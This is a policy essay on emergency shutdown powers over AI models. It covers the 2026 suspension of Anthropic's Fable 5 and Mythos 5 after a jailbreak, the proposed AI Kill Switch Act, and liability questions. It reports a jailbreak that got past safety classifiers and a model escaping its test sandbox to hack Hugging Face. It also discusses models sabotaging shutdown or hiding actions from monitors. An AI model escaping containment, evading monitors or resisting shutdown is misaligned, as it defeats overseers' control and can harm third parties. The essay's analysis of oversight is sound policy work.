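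In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a narrower theory, under which an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool is itself controlled technology. That would cover a small share of Fable 5's answers, but the letter covered access to the whole model. Rozenshtein still called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems the stronger one now that the text is public.

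### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Three colleagues in a San Jose office might be an American, a Canadian with a green card and a Canadian on a work visa, all logging in from the same network through the same company account. The letter would have barred only the Canadian on the visa, and Anthropic could not have identified that person from anything it could see. The company wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

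Anthropic could have asked users whether they were foreign persons. But if 10 million people in the United States used the models, 5% of them were foreign persons, and 90% of those answered truthfully, the other 50,000 would have kept their access, and each one's access could have counted as an unlicensed export. Anthropic could be certain of complying that evening only by switching the models off for everyone, much as a county can keep outsiders off a residents-only street in Waze only by closing it to all drivers. With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have kept the models on for companies that already check their employees' citizenship for other export-controlled work.

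The letter probably singled out foreigners because export law was the only tool immediately available, as IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues. Officials had asked for both models to come down altogether, so the total shutdown was closer to what they wanted than the order's terms were. They can't count on the same result next time, because a company with controls on users' nationality could obey an identical letter and still serve every American, including criminals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies to evaluate whether they need such controls.

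Lutnick's next letter, on June 26, was much easier to apply. It allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic knows which organisation holds each account, so it could restore access for those users and keep the rest out.

### Was the danger real?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had also spent months warning publicly about the dangers of this class of model. Officials who had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear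 bomb were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down.

Officials had other worries too. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These earlier concerns weaken the account of the order as a reluctant last resort, but they may explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which the Amazon jailbreak did not involve. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, which shows that a narrower request could work.

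Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Such use would have been a good reason to hurry, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials never raised it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. When it later tested the examples on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's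 invitation, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

No official seems to have published a test in which the jailbreak made Fable 5 do something weaker models couldn't. The government could fairly reply that a safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a harmful one, and that officials couldn't find out in an afternoon whether it would. That is a decent argument for a pause of a few days with a fixed end, but a much weaker one for a worldwide order with no end date.

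Anthropic also argued that the standard was unworkable. It suspects that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every release. An administration official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above are a concern. This narrower standard answers part of the objection, but the order still treated a jailbreak that exposed ordinary capabilities as if it had exposed the dangerous ones.

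An order could instead have restricted a capability, for example by requiring Fable 5 to refuse all requests to look for security flaws until Anthropic had fixed the problem. But Anthropic would have needed a classifier to enforce it, and the jailbreak had just got past the classifiers. The jailbreak was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is a routine request from programmers.

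### Secrecy and suspicion

Is-informed letters are confidential, which is reasonable when they concern a suspicious buyer of chip equipment. But in this case a very large number of people noticed that a product had disappeared, and they learned why from the company, which had just lost its argument with the government. The government still hadn't released the order or its reasons when Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

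The secrecy made it hard to confirm or rule out the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order had any connection to the dispute.

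Some evidence supports Sacks. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, although OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got a legal order after it. Published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether the government was treating the two companies alike.

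### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Its complaint calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). "Existential" seems exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The government lifted the order a week later, apparently before any ruling. Whether anyone owes such a customer compensation is a separate question.

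The harm to security may have been greater. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software could not use it for two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nobody seems to have published a count of the users affected or the work interrupted.

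The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. They had no exemption until the June 26 letter, so Anthropic presumably had to work on the fix without them for the first two weeks.

### Eighteen days to lift it

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the order and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick had told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but apparently not what would end the order.

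According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the partial exemption of June 26 restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. This makes some sense, since the government could vet those organisations but not the public. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

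The order did lead to a new safeguard and several commitments from Anthropic. The company trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

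The early access and prompt notice may matter more than the classifier, since they let both sides discuss the next jailbreak before anyone sets a 90-minute deadline. No one can know whether Anthropic would have promised as much without a shutdown. It had worked with the government on testing before the launch, but Amodei had not committed to pulling the model when officials asked.

### Italy, China and the Grok blocks

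Other governments had already restricted AI services that people were using, and most of them chose limits that someone could apply.

| Case | Who applied the limit | What it covered | Speed | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic and cloud providers | Foreign persons on paper, everyone in practice | Under five hours | 18 days until the order was lifted |
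| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | Users in Italy | About a day | About four weeks |
| Chinese chatbots, 2025 | The chatbot companies | Image recognition during exam hours | Arranged in advance | The days of the exam |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Internet providers | Users in each country | Apparently the same day | About three weeks and 12 days |

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked connections from Italy without changing access elsewhere. This was possible because an internet connection usually reveals the user's country, though not the user's nationality. Some Italians bypassed the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another place.

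The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it. Such an order works only if the operator obeys or the authority can compel someone else who controls access. The Commerce Department didn't have this problem because the company it was dealing with was in San Francisco.

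China had the narrowest limit. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs, so that students couldn't photograph the exam paper and ask for the answers. Users could still type questions, and image recognition returned after the exam hours. The companies told users this was to keep the exam fair. The authorities don't seem to have published an order, so the companies may have acted on a private instruction or on their own initiative. A scheduled exam is also a much easier case than an unexpected jailbreak.

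In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia acted without going through the operator. Both had internet providers block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. A government can do this without the company's help, but the block is imprecise because a provider can block a website but not one kind of image. The Malaysian block was also easy to evade with a VPN, and Grok kept answering people on the social network X. Both governments restored access after the companies promised better safeguards.

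The ChatGPT case ended in the most orderly way. On April 12, 2023, less than two weeks after the block began, the Italian authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make and gave it until the end of the month to make most of them. OpenAI made enough of the changes to return on April 28. The Italian shutdown lasted longer than the American one, but for more than half of that time the company and its users knew what would bring the service back.

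## Emergency powers over AI models now proposed

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Congress had never created a power specifically for suspending AI models. Six weeks later, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict an AI model or shut it down.

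The term "kill switch" comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants commonly have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. According to DW, AI companies' safety commitments are voluntary and don't require a kill switch.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a model, or a system built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90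 days of enactment and then every year.

Which models a dollar threshold covers depends on prices. If cloud computing prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing power to build would take only $75 million, and might fall outside the law without being any safer. The revenue test can also miss new models. Read narrowly, it counts only revenue from the model in question, and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it came out in June 2026. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's covered models. Even then, a start-up whose first model became a huge success in March would stay outside the law until the following January.

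It is sensible to include companies that run systems built on someone else's model. The Secretary could then send an order directly to any cloud company that earned enough from the technology, instead of relying on the developer to pass it on, as happened in June.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists throttling, or slowing a model down, as a required ability, but the bill includes it only among the measures that the Secretary must "consider" requiring. The others are disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These measures would do the least damage to customers,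 but the Secretary could decide not to require them.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
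- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, meaning adversarial tests in a controlled environment, or other structured testing.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident fits the fourth kind fairly well. It began in a test, but Hugging Face's servers are not a controlled environment. OpenAI could still argue that the exception for "other structured testing" applied.

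The bill probably wouldn't have covered the other incident, which led to the June order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5. Nobody died, and the model did what its users wanted. A determined Secretary might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but would still have to get around the exception for testing. The bill mainly addresses models that misbehave by themselves, whereas officials in June were worried about people misusing one. To act against misuse, the government would still need export law or would have to wait until the misuse caused deaths or damage.

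The fourth kind is also very broad. Suppose a shop tells an agent to archive old customer records, and the agent deletes them to free up space. This is arguably a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent has pursued a goal nobody intended. The bill guards against a shutdown over a few lost records mainly by requiring that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

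Detection may be the slowest step, as it was in west Altadena. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary can't respond until someone in government knows about it.

### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order.

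A company that receives an order must do three things "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of how the system has been running) so that investigators can find out what happened. It must notify operators and users, as far as it can, of the order and how it might affect them. It must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

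The text sets no deadline for the ordered action itself, although a company can't confirm a shutdown before completing it. "As soon as practicable" could mean the hours Anthropic took in June or the two minutes California gives robotaxi companies. The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into each order, but a company would need to know the deadline in advance to prepare for it.

The bill doesn't specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. This gap should be easy to close, since one federal office would send orders to a few large companies, and they could exchange cryptographic keys and phone numbers beforehand. They would need to do this because a forged order to shut down a popular model could do enormous damage.

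The confirmation step is better than anything in the road channels, because the company must report back and the Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.

The appeal procedure favours the government. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. If the June order had been issued under this bill, Anthropic's petition would have been due on Sunday, June 14, at 5:21 p.m., and the reply by the same time on Friday, June 19. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Customers have no right to petition, even if their business depends on the model.

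An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary doesn't have to state what would end it. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require its publication.

The bill is not law and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. With little time left, its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

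### California, other bills and the European Union

California's proposal began with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18. The order directed a state agency to report by November 16 on possible changes to the law, including a kill switch for the most advanced models that independent organisations would continually test. It did not create any power to shut anything down. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

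California released the recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut a model down.

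These provisions improve on the federal bill. A demonstration can reveal a broken switch before anyone needs to use it, and the shorter reporting period would speed up detection by up to 13 days. Giving the company the first chance to act also makes a rushed order less likely. But the state would need to define refusal, because it isn't obvious whether an AI company as hard to reach as Waymo was during the San Francisco blackout would count as refusing.

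California legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January. An ordinary state law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. A separate ballot proposal would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm", according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

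In Congress, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19. The outline includes a targeted power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this power would let officials act before an incident occurs. An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and penalise companies for near misses.

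The European Union already has such a power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a provider that ignores a request. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that doesn't depend on the price of computing.

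| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | A breach of the Act, or a serious concern about systemic risk |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | European Commission |
| Measures | From suspending one account to full shutdown | Immediate shutdown | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
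| Deadline | None for the action; "as soon as practicable" for confirming it | "Immediate" | None in Article 93 |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | For legislators to settle | EU courts |
| Expiry | None | For legislators to settle | None in Article 93 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not law | No bill yet | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

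The European power is the only one of the three in force, but its procedure is slow. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the evaluation also takes time. That pace is adequate for a model that has become too risky to sell, but too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking a hospital's computers.

### Vague triggers and dependent services

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name who decides, so the first objection is too harsh on it, but the objection about when a shutdown would be justified is fair. Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", which are judgements that nobody can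 measure.

More precise triggers tend to come later. A threshold of 10 deaths is easy to verify, but it is met only after 10 people have died. An earlier trigger, such as a model pursuing an unintended goal, requires more judgement and is easier to apply too broadly. Congress could match the measure to the quality of the evidence. A suspected loss of control might justify throttling a model or disabling one capability for a day, while a full shutdown would require serious harm or evidence that it was close. The word "proportionate" suggests a similar approach, but it lets the official who wants the order decide which measure fits the evidence.

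TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that the bill raises continuity questions for companies that build on a model. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen object more strongly in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They describe a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, and dismiss kill switches as bad policy inspired by science fiction.

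A shutdown could itself cause a disaster. If airports came to depend on a model to manage traffic, switching it off at noon would do some of the same damage as an attack. The best protection is to fall back to an earlier version, an option the Secretary must consider but doesn't have to choose. In June, Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to a weaker one. A company could test such a switch every few months and also find out which customers had no fallback.

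The risk of disruption seems to justify requiring gradual measures, but not going without emergency powers altogether. The June order shows that the government will find some power to use in a crisis, and export law offered no gradual measures. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) likewise treats that episode as evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable regulatory system.

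### Speech and political use

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, overstates the bill's reach in objecting that it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The Secretary would have to find that an incident occurred and defend the finding in court. But the Secretary, the director of CISA and the two officials the Secretary must consult all serve under the same president. One of those two is the Commerce Secretary, whose department sent the June letter. Consultation would therefore be a poor safeguard against a president who wanted to punish a company.

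The power over single accounts also deserves more attention. Once an incident has occurred, an order may suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The sponsors probably had hackers in mind, but many people break long terms of service in small ways, and the bill gives a suspended user no appeal. An official could try to use an unrelated incident to cut off a troublesome journalist. The proportionality requirement should defeat such an order, but only if somebody with standing challenges it, and the company may not go to court over one customer.

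American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, which partly determines whether a shutdown would violate the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that it is. Users may still have a right to receive information from a chatbot. An order to stop an agent that is breaking into computers should survive a First Amendment challenge because it concerns what the system does, but an order that followed embarrassing answers about a politician would be much more vulnerable. The bill could help by stating that the content of lawful answers is never a ground for an order.

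Public support doesn't settle these objections. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. A voter could support that requirement and still not want this Secretary, or the next one, to decide when companies use it.

### What governments have done with internet shutdowns

Governments have had a similar power over communication networks for years, so their record is some evidence of how they might use emergency powers over AI models. The digital rights group Access Now counted 283 internet shutdowns in 39 countries in 2023, and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Myanmar had 85 of the 2024 shutdowns and India had 84. Governments usually cite public safety, but many shutdowns coincide with protests, elections or armed conflict, when the authorities also have other reasons to stop people from communicating.

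India is the more useful comparison, because it is a democracy whose rules contain several safeguards that the American bill lacks. In January 2020, its Supreme Court ruled that the authorities must publish shutdown orders and can't suspend the internet indefinitely. Since November 2020, the rules have limited each order to 15 days and required a committee to review it within five working days.

The safeguards didn't stop the shutdowns. Officials can issue a new order when the old one runs out, and the review committees consist of other senior officials. In Kashmir, high-speed mobile internet stayed off for 18 months, until February 2021, more than a year after the court's ruling. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept records of shutdowns across the country. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether the power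 works or how often officials misuse it.

The comparison is imperfect because an internet shutdown cuts off everyone in a region, whereas suspending one AI model leaves its competitors running and so is a weaker tool for silencing people. American courts may also act faster than India's. But India's experience suggests that an expiry date does little good if the same official can renew the order.

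Suppose an official wrongly suspends a model. If the suspension was an honest mistake, the official lifts it as soon as a review is due. If the motive was political, the official upholds and renews it for as long as possible. Assume also that an ordinary court case takes 90 days and that a judge who sees the evidence sides with the company.

| Safeguard | Time offline after an honest mistake | Time offline after a political order |
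| --- | --- | --- |
| The bill's petition to the Secretary | Up to 7 days | 90 days |
| Expiry after 3 days, renewable by the Secretary | 3 days | 90 days |
| Expiry after 3 days, renewable only by a court | 3 days | 3 days |

A company might get an emergency ruling in less than 90 days, but it would have to persuade the court to intervene. The third safeguard puts that burden on the government instead, and the order ends if the government doesn't try to meet it.

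The three-day limit could end a justified order too soon. A judge might need longer to understand the evidence, and a dangerous model could return while the parties were still arguing. Congress could let a judge extend the order for a week to study the case. The risk seems acceptable, since officials could still act at once and would need a judge's approval only to continue.

A judge can end one bad order, but only a public list would reveal a pattern of orders against the president's critics. The government could publish each order within a day or two, along with its legal basis and the conditions for lifting it, and still withhold the details of any jailbreak.

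### Two governments, one model

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* describes the angry response from state leaders, and the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) called the order a threat to preempt, or override, laws that protect the public. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and overriding one normally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Kill Switch Act has no general clause that overrides state shutdown powers.

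Two restrictive orders rarely conflict. If California ordered a model off and Homeland Security only ordered it to run more slowly, the company could obey both by keeping it off, much as a robotaxi obeys two overlapping directives. A conflict arises when one government needs a model that another has ordered off. If a California order had also been in force last June, the federal agencies that regained Mythos 5 early might have lost it again. The Kill Switch Act would not give the Secretary the power to order it back on.

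It is also unclear how far a state's order should reach. A block on users in California, like Italy's on ChatGPT, would be easier to defend as a local measure, but it would do little to stop an agent attacking computers from a server in Virginia. A shutdown everywhere would stop the agent, but it would be harder to defend legally because one state would be deciding for the whole country.

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states should act unless Congress does, and Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum standard. The SAFE AI Act outline would also let states go further than federal law. A minimum standard works well for safety tests because a company can meet the stricter state requirement. Emergency orders also require a rule about who may switch the model back on. The simplest rule might be to let a state order a shutdown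 for a few days and allow only a federal court to extend it.

### Models that no order reaches

All these powers depend on a company that is able and willing to obey. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available, but a new definition can't remove those copies. A foreign company may ignore the order, as DeepSeek did in Italy. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline bluntly expresses the worry that a country that can stop its own models is still exposed to American ones.

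This is a strong argument against relying on a kill switch alone, but a much weaker argument against having one. A few companies serve most users of the most capable models, so a power over those companies covers much of the risk, at least until open-weight models catch up.

The hardest case is a company that wants to obey but can't, as in Bambauer and Nguyen's scenario, where the AI has changed the passwords on its own servers. Officials might then want to cut the electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so quickly. Officials also might not know which building the system was running in, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. If the company didn't act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

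Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and the government to check that they used it. But the bill provides no other measure if a shutdown fails. If a model sabotages its own shutdown, that counts as a new covered incident, which allows the Secretary to order another shutdown.

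## Who is liable when an order is wrong, late or ignored

People harmed when a shutdown order fails would have to sue for compensation, since a second order can't undo the harm. The same is true of a driver whom an app routed into a fire, or a business that lost its AI model because of a mistaken order. American law makes most of these suits hard to win, for reasons that depend on who made the mistake.

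| What went wrong | Whom to sue | Usual claim | What usually defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The authority sent a wrong order | The authority | Negligence, or a taking of property | Immunity for discretionary decisions |
| The authority sent no order | The authority | Failure to protect or warn | The same immunity, and no duty to any particular person |
| The operator applied a correct order late or not at all | The operator | Negligence, or a defective product | No duty to the user, the user's own fault, or lack of proof that acting sooner would have helped |
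| The operator obeyed a wrong order | The operator | Negligence, or breach of contract | The order itself, as an excuse |

### When the authority sends a wrong order

People can sue an American government for damages only where the law allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many suits over careless federal employees but excludes "discretionary" functions. Courts apply this exclusion when the employee had a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves weighing policy, such as safety against cost. The exclusion doesn't cover an employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule, because the rule left the employee no choice.

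California protects its officials in a similar way, and its courts separate basic policy decisions from the work of carrying them out. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), the state placed a dangerous teenager with a foster mother without warning her. California's Supreme Court held that the failure to warn was not a protected policy decision.

In the invented Alder Canyon fire, closing the uphill side and leaving the downhill side open is a policy judgement. A resident would have a better chance suing over the slip of entering the coordinates in reverse, which makes Waze close the residents' way out. But California also has separate immunities for discretionary acts under its emergency services law and for injuries caused in fighting fires, and the county would surely argue that one of them covers the closure.

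Businesses are even less likely to recover money from the federal government. The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June 2026 order, would be very unlikely to win damages even if it proved that officials had been negligent. Its only realistic hope would be for a court to lift the order.

The Fifth Amendment offers another route to compensation, since it requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The claim would be strong if officials had seized Anthropic's servers. But an order to switch off a model leaves the model with its owner, and courts then usually weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Eighteen days of lost sales would probably fall well short of a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court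 held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

Customers have a weaker claim than the company. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the war, so a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it. A software firm that loses access to a supplier's model is in much the same position.

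### When no order comes

A decision not to send an order is usually discretionary too. Courts also tend to hold that a duty to protect the public is not a duty to any particular resident. The main exception is a specific promise. If a dispatcher tells a caller to stay put because a crew is on its way, and the caller relies on that, the agency may owe that caller a duty of care.

Lawyers therefore look for a private defendant. Kerr County sent no IPAWS alert of its own during the Texas floods of July 2025, and parents of girls who died at Camp Mystic sued the camp. Survivors of the Eaton Fire sued Southern California Edison, the electricity company whose equipment they blame for starting it.

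This immunity is reasonable because an official who might have to pay for every mistake would hesitate in situations where people die if action is delayed. But it also removes the legal pressure on a county that never practised sending alerts, so any pressure has to come from voters, reviews and the press.

A federal agency loses its legal protection for discretionary decisions when a specific, mandatory rule dictates what it must do. An agency that writes "send the correction within five minutes" is therefore easier to sue than one that writes "send a correction when appropriate." A legislature that wants precise checklists may have to state that breaking one is not grounds for a suit.

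### The collapsed bridge in North Carolina

Philip Paxson drowned on September 30, 2022, when he drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google a year later, saying its Maps app had sent him that way, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). Google said that it aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the suit.

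The bridge had collapsed in 2013. The family alleges that a resident reported it twice in 2020 through the app's "Suggest an edit" feature, and that Google acknowledged the reports as "in review" but did nothing. The map allegedly still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, more than six months after Paxson's death. The family also faults Google for not noticing that no car had crossed in nine years. That criticism seems fair, since Waze, which Google owns, can detect closed roads from missing traffic.

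Google had received no official order about the bridge. Schoenbaum (2023) reported that local and state officials did not maintain it and that it had no barriers or warning signs. Paxson's family also sued a man and two companies that it says were responsible for the bridge or the land. If Google owed Paxson a duty because of two messages from a resident, a platform would surely owe one after a formal closure from a county. If Google wins, a formal closure might still lead to a different result in another case.

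The claims against Google are for negligence and for gross or wilful negligence. North Carolina is one of the few states where a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault normally recovers nothing, so Google could answer the ordinary negligence claim by arguing that Paxson should have seen the gap, though it was dark and raining. That rule doesn't protect a defendant whose negligence was gross.

No court seems to have published a ruling on whether Google owed Paxson a duty.

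### Does a navigation app owe its users a duty?

In the best-known ruling so far, a trial judge dismissed Lauren Rosenberg's claim against Google in 2011. She had followed Google's walking directions onto a Utah highway without sidewalks, where a car hit her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* excerpts the decision. The judge accepted that harm was foreseeable but thought it unlikely, because pedestrians are supposed to look before they cross. He also treated Google as a publisher, comparing it to the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that an appeals court had declined to hold liable for the book's errors.

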